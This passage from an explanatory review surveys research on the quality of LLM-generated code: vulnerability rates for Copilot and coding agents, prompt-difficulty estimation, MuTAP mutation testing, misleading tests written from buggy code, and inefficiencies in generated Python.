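That calculation is also inconclusive, because it gives more weight to scenarios with more suggestions. Stricter removal of duplicates cut one login scenario from 25 suggestions in the original study to one, while an authentication scenario went from 10 to 32. If each of the 22 scenarios counts equally, the rate falls from 36% to 27%. It fell in 12 scenarios, rose in 9 and stayed at zero in one. Copilot may well have become somewhat safer, but the study is weak evidence for that. It is much better evidence that Copilot still suggested vulnerable code in 2023, often for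 simple and well-known problems.

### Copilot's code in real projects

The researchers chose scenarios that invite a particular weakness, so 38% and 27% are not the rates at which Copilot writes vulnerable code in everyday use. A function that calculates an average or formats a date, for example, gives few opportunities for a weakness. On the other hand, the researchers checked for only one weakness at a time, so they will have missed others.

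To see what ends up in real projects, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched GitHub for code that developers had labelled as AI-written. The latest version of their paper, from 2025, covers 733 files, 672 of them from Copilot and the rest from two similar assistants. They ran CodeQL and a second analysis tool on each file, looked for every type of weakness the tools could detect, and removed false alarms by hand. They found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files. (Majdinasab and colleagues quote about 36% from an earlier version.)

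The Python figure is probably close to the replication's 27% only by coincidence. Fu and colleagues counted files with any weakness, and longer files have more chances to contain one. Half of their files had more than 74 lines, while half of the programs in the replication had no more than 42. Developers had also chosen, and perhaps edited, the code before it reached GitHub. Few developers label AI-written code, and most of the projects were small and little known, so the sample may not be typical.

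A similar count gave a much lower figure. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and reported a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Results from real projects evidently depend a good deal on how researchers find the files and which tools they use to check them.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Later studies of models answering short prompts found widely varying rates of vulnerable code. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, cites an evaluation by Yan and colleagues in which the rate for Python code ranged from 9.8% to 42.1% across models. But many programmers now use coding agents, which work on whole projects, and researchers have had to design new tests for them.

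Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A human programmer had first written each feature insecurely, and someone had later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to rewrite it without mentioning the particular danger, and tested separately whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. They tried four models with three agent programs, the software that lets a model work on a project. Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. About 79% of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

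One of those solutions was a function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. It gave the right answers but returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version deliberately takes about the same time in every case, because an attacker can use differences in timing to learn which usernames exist. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

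Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested newer models in seven languages. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, which ranged from writing a single missing function to writing a large part of a project, and again left security out of the instructions. The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, producing code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. Some of the authors work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models tested. Qwen3.8-Max also helped write the tasks, though it ranked in the middle.

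The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is often a local check that an index is within range. They did worst where the code had to withhold information that a user should not see. Across all six agents, only 0.7% of attempts at those tasks produced code that both worked and was secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include checks that are part of writing code well, but seldom work out how someone might misuse the finished program. In one Java task, Kimi-K3 introduced unsafe deserialisation by reading an uploaded file with an unsafe YAML loader, much as Copilot had done in Python. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader.

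When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The share of its working solutions that were secure rose from about 28% to 53%. Two other models improved by 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only 1. Much of the weakness in the main results therefore came from models not attending to security unless asked, although even GPT-5.6 Sol left nearly half of its working solutions vulnerable after the reminder.

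These two benchmarks test agents on tasks where people are known to have written insecure code, so they do not show that agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues used only features that a person had already written insecurely, so the original programmers would score zero for security on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues also started from real vulnerabilities, and for most tasks they favoured cases with large fixes in large projects.

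### Why the rates do not form a trend

The surrounding code can matter as much as the model. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the code containing 20 known memory faults from C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. They prepared two versions of each project, one with secure similar code elsewhere and one with insecure similar code. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known fault in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42.0% when it was insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. This closely resembles what Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 when they added a safe or unsafe database function to Copilot's prompt.

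The agent program also affects the results. When the security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 on the SusVibes tasks, 29% of the model's solutions both worked and were secure with Cursor, compared with 19.0% with Claude Code.

Researchers also count different things. The Copilot studies give the share of suggestions with one particular weakness, whether or not the code works. The agent benchmarks give the share of tasks for which the agent's solution works and passes the security tests, so a solution that doesn't work lowers the score even if it contains no vulnerability. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) found at least one "security smell" in 38.9% of 4,022 sets of changes that coding agents had submitted to software projects. A smell is a sign of a possible security problem, not a confirmed vulnerability. Most of the smells (82.3%) concerned the integrity of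 the software supply chain.

Because of these differences, the studies don't show that the share of secure code fell from about 73% for Copilot in 2023 to 25% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The Copilot scenarios were a few lines long, while many of the later tasks involve hundreds or thousands of lines of code.

Endor Labs made a fairer comparison by running several Claude models on the same SusVibes tasks with the same agent program, Claude Code. The share of tasks with working and secure solutions was 6.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.4% for Opus 4.5, 10.6% for Opus 4.6 and 19.0% for Fable 5. The improvement across the three older models mostly reflects better programming, since the share of their working solutions that were secure stayed between 12% and 14%. That share was 32% for Fable 5.

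That is tentative evidence of real progress on security. Endor Labs sells security products, and it has changed how it detects solutions that a model has copied from memory. Fable 5 also produced fewer working solutions than Opus 4.6, which suggests the conditions may have differed. Even if the improvement is entirely real, about two thirds of Fable 5's working solutions to these tasks were still vulnerable.

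## What passing the tests does not show

After studying 333 buggy programs, Tambon and colleagues suggest that people who use LLMs to write code give the model more information, such as which version of a library to use. In a task that involved reading XML files, for example, some programs used `getchildren()`, which works only in older versions of Python. Others used the newer function, so naming the version might have prevented the mistake.

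Tambon and colleagues also recommend "more testing, less trusting". They advise users to test generated code and put some of the tests in the prompt, though the tests may still not catch a misinterpretation or a missing corner case. If a function needs a very detailed description, a programmer who knows what it should look like may do better to write it by hand. They think generated code is more useful to someone who has no idea how to start, although that person is also less likely to notice its mistakes.

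They did not test this advice, but three other papers that Nikanjam co-authored bear on it.

### One task, eighteen prompts

A benchmark usually describes each task in a single prompt, so when a model fails, it is unclear whether the task or the wording was the cause. To separate the two, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues had GPT-4 write 18 prompts for each task in *TaskEval* (2024). Six give only the inputs, the outputs and the general aim, six also describe how the reference solution works, and six describe that solution almost line by line. Five models, the strongest of which was GPT-3.5, each wrote five programs per prompt, or 90 per task. The tasks were 200 functions from ClassEval, where the model completes part of a larger class, and the 164 problems of HumanEval+, which adds unit tests to the problems OpenAI used to test Codex.

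The researchers then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. In their version, the expected share of correct programs is

E = 1 / (1 + (δ/(1−δ))^a × ((1−θ)/θ)^a)

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, both between 0 and 1. The number a, called the discriminant, sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model should be right half the time. On a task with a difficulty of 0.3, a model with an ability of 0.7 should be right 70% of the time if a is 0.5, and 84% of the time if a is 1.

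A single prompt can be misleading about how hard a task is. One task was to write a function that returns an SQL command for selecting people in an age range. All five models solved it with the benchmark's prompt, which included an example of the finished command, but its estimated difficulty was 0.75. The researchers had left examples out of their own prompts. Another task was to check whether a list is sorted, returning false if it has "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". All five models failed with that wording, even though the prompt included examples. But the task's estimated difficulty was 0.17, and the models did better when the prompt said "appears more than twice".

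Both estimates should be read with some caution. The SQL command can be written in several equivalent ways, and without the example, the prompt may not have made clear which one the tests accepted. The sorting task may look easier than it is because 12 of its 18 prompts described how the reference solution worked.

The method also exposed faulty prompts. On 12 tasks, most models did badly and weaker models outperformed stronger ones. The researchers found problems with the prompts for 8 of these tasks. One prompt asked for a cosine function that takes an angle in degrees and uses a helper function. The helper already converted degrees to radians, but the prompt did not show the helper's code, so most models converted the angle twice.

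A single benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a model will do on any particular task. It may still be good enough for ranking models, since the estimated abilities put the five models in the expected order.

The results support the advice that users should give more information, but they also show that it has to be the right information. An example was decisive in the SQL task but did not help in the sorting task, where a clearer sentence did. It is also hard to guess which tasks need a fuller prompt. Paid developers estimated how long 120 of the tasks would take them, and their estimates agreed poorly with the tasks' difficulty for the models (0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One task was to replace the spaces in a text with underscores, but to replace any run of more than two spaces with a single dash. The developers' median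 estimate was five minutes, but its difficulty for the models was 0.96 because their programs kept mixing up the two rules.

### Planting faults to find missing tests

Mutation testing is a way of checking whether tests are good enough to catch bugs. Take a function that charges children under 12 a lower fare:

```python
def fare(age):
    child = age < 12
    return 5 if child else 10
```

Suppose one test expects a fare of 5 at age 8 and another expects 10 at age 30. A mutation tool makes copies of the function, called mutants, each with one small fault. A mutant with `age > 12` in place of `age < 12` charges the eight-year-old 10, so a test fails and "kills" it. But a mutant with `age <= 12` survives, because it gives the right fare at both 8 and 30. Its survival shows that the tests should include one that expects a fare of 10 at age 12. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that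 the tests kill.

Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing*, built a tool called MuTAP that feeds the survivors back to an LLM. It works in six steps:

1. The model (Codex or Llama 2 Chat) receives a function and a request for tests, without any description of what the function is for.
2. If a test is not valid Python, MuTAP asks the model to correct it. If that fails, it cuts the test off before the faulty line.
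3. MuTAP runs the function on each test's input. Where the test expects a different answer, MuTAP replaces the expected answer with the function's own output.
4. It creates mutants of the function and runs the tests on them.
5. If a mutant survives, MuTAP adds it and the existing tests to the prompt, tells the model that the tests cannot detect the fault, and asks for a new test.
6. It repeats this with other survivors until the tests kill every mutant or it has tried them all. It then drops any test that does not raise the mutation score.

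One of the functions, `choose_num(x, y)`, returns the largest even number from x to y, or −1 if there is none. None of Llama 2's first three tests reached the line that handles a range containing only one odd number. MuTAP then prompted the model with a mutant that had a fault in that line, and the model wrote a test that expects −1 for the range from 5 to 5, which kills the mutant. The test was correct, although the model's explanation confused the mutant with the original.

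The researchers tried the tests on 1,710 faulty student programs from the same collection that they had used to compare Copilot with students. They compared MuTAP with Pynguin, an established tool that searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible, and with the LLMs' tests after repair but without feedback from mutants. These are the results when the prompt included two worked examples:

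| Source of the tests | Faulty programs caught, out of 1,710 |
|---|---|
| Pynguin | 1,155 (67.5%) |
| Codex, repaired tests | 1,411 (82.5%) |
| Codex, with MuTAP's feedback | 1,529 (89.4%) |
| Llama 2 Chat, repaired tests | 1,512 (88.4%) |
| Llama 2 Chat, with MuTAP's feedback | 1,623 (94.9%) |

With Llama 2, MuTAP caught 468 more buggy student programs than Pynguin. The LLM's repaired tests accounted for 357 of these, and feedback from mutants added the other 111. The students were all working on the same five assignments, so these figures depend on only five sets of tests. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues also did not check how many more bugs the model would have caught if simply asked for more tests, so some of the 111 may be due to the extra attempts.

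### When the tests repeat the mistake

A more serious limitation of MuTAP's tests is that MuTAP always started from a correct reference solution. Before the repair in step 3, about 63% of the expected answers in Llama 2's tests were wrong, and MuTAP took the right ones from the function. A faulty function would have passed its faults on to the tests. Given the version of `fare` with `age <= 12`, MuTAP would have produced tests that pass only if a 12-year-old's fare is 5. The method therefore suits code that already works and that a developer wants to protect from later changes. It is less suited to a newly generated function, because the developer does not yet know whether it works.

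Models also tend to accept faulty code without any such repair step. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, once from the buggy version and once from the fixed one. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if they were stored in different types of object. The buggy version returned false when the types differed, and a model that was shown this version wrote a test that passed only if the method returned false.

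When the prompt contained the buggy code, 3.84% of the models' tests passed only if the bug was present, and 2.98% revealed the bug. With the fixed code, those shares were 0.46% and 8.51%. Using a stronger model does not solve the problem, because the models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also wrote the most misleading ones from buggy code. The models did better when they first described what the method was meant to do, and then wrote tests from that description without the code. On average, they found the bug in 73 methods instead of 45, but in only 52 when the code stayed in the prompt beside the description.

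Misleading tests can also stay in a project for a long time. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. An LLM then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the LLM's tests passed only because of the fault, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Existing tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would keep the misleading tests and discard the ones that revealed the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the misleading tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail and might think the fix was wrong.

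In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied the case where LLMs write both the code and the tests. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models and set aside 59% as easy to catch. From the rest they kept the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066. The generated tests included an input that exposed the fault in roughly a third of these programs, but they reported a fault in only 1% to 2%. In most cases where a test ran such an input but missed the fault, it expected the wrong answer.

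Tests chosen for their mutation score exposed 32.2% of the faults, compared with 38.9% for tests chosen to exercise every branch of the code. This gives some reason to doubt that mutation testing is the best guide for LLM-written code, although Hamidi and colleagues selected from existing tests, whereas MuTAP asks a model for new ones. Hiding the code and working out the expected answers from the task description raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average. Some of the remaining failures were not due to the tests, because half of the prompts for the code were deliberately vague or incomplete, and a tester cannot work out the right answer from a description that omits it.

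More testing is therefore good advice only if the expected answers come from a source other than the code, such as a clear description of what the program should do or a person who knows.

### Correct but wasteful

Code can pass correct unit tests and still be slow or hard to maintain. In *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code*, Abbassi, Da Silva, Nikanjam and Khomh looked for such problems. The figures here come from the preprint, *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025). Three small open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma) each wrote one program for each of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks. GPT-4o-mini commented on the 492 programs, and two of the researchers then labelled them by hand, using the comments as a starting point.

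| Category | Share of programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | 68.5% | The code meets only some of the requirements. |
| Performance | 34.15% | The code uses more time or memory than it needs. |
| Maintainability | 21.14% | The code has an unnecessary `else`. |
| Errors | 5.69% | The code uses a library without importing it. |
| Readability | 4.67% | A variable has a confusing name. |

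A third of the programs (33.54%) had problems in more than one category, and about a tenth had none.

One correct but wasteful program checks whether a number is prime by trying every divisor up to the number itself. It could stop at the square root, because if n = a × b, then a and b cannot both exceed √n. For a prime near one million, that means about a thousand divisions instead of a million. Both versions give the same answers, so both pass the same tests. This fault appeared in only 3 programs. Choosing a slower algorithm altogether was much more common, at 18.5%.

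"Inefficiency" is a confusing name for this collection, since the largest category is mostly code that does the wrong thing. Thirty-six percent of the programs had no meaningful logic or met none of the requirements. Abbassi and colleagues argue that the three models are representative because their performance approaches GPT-4's, but that is hard to believe given this figure.

CodeLlama had the fewest logic problems (60%) and the most performance problems (49%). As with Codex and corner cases, the stronger model's code may be sound enough for subtler faults to show. CodeLlama was the best of the three models here but the weakest of the five in Nikanjam's *TaskEval*, behind versions of the other two. Different prompts or model versions may explain this discrepancy, which is another reason not to rely on a single benchmark score.

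The 58 LLM users who answered the researchers' survey cared more about correctness than speed, and some said they optimised code by hand only when necessary. That seems reasonable for a prime test that runs occasionally on small numbers, but it would be a mistake in code that runs millions of times a day.

### Agents that test and repair their own code

Coding agents now do much of the testing that Tambon and colleagues asked users to do. They run the code, read the error messages and try again. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or solutions in training. Even so, outright failure on a well-specified task with good tests is a much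 smaller problem than it was for Codex.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Kadam then compared ten techniques with a simple method called best-of-n on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls to the model. Best-of-n generates several programs from the same prompt and keeps the one ranked highest, partly by static analysis.

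Best-of-n usually matched or beat asking for high-quality code, making a plan first or having the model review its own work. Repeatedly sending a static analyser's warnings back to the model beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings, and an LLM judge rated the resulting code lower. On one model, this loop also reduced the share of HumanEval+ problems solved by almost 10 percentage points. The loop checked its changes against the public tests, so some of the code clearly passed those tests but failed others. However, no technique had a clear effect on correctness in programming contests held after the models' training, so much of the loss may be specific to HumanEval+.

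In a larger comparison on one model, Gemma 4 31B, 51 of 66 published techniques beat a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins. Much of the reported benefit of these techniques may therefore come from making more attempts, which may also explain part of MuTAP's gain. These experiments used short functions, and Kadam leaves open whether the results apply to agents working on whole projects.

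Some problems seem to persist in agents' work. Kadam found that, among 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not faster code. Kadam also cites SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Asking for good quality made the initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline.

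The 333-bug paper's suggestion to write code by hand has probably aged more than its other advice. It made sense when a model completed one function at a time and often got it wrong. It still makes sense for a short function with fiddly rules, like the one with the underscores and dashes, where a precise description takes about as long to write as the code. For larger tasks, describing the work to an agent is usually much quicker than doing it. The programmer's time is then probably better spent deciding the correct answers for the tests, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that its incorrect code passes.
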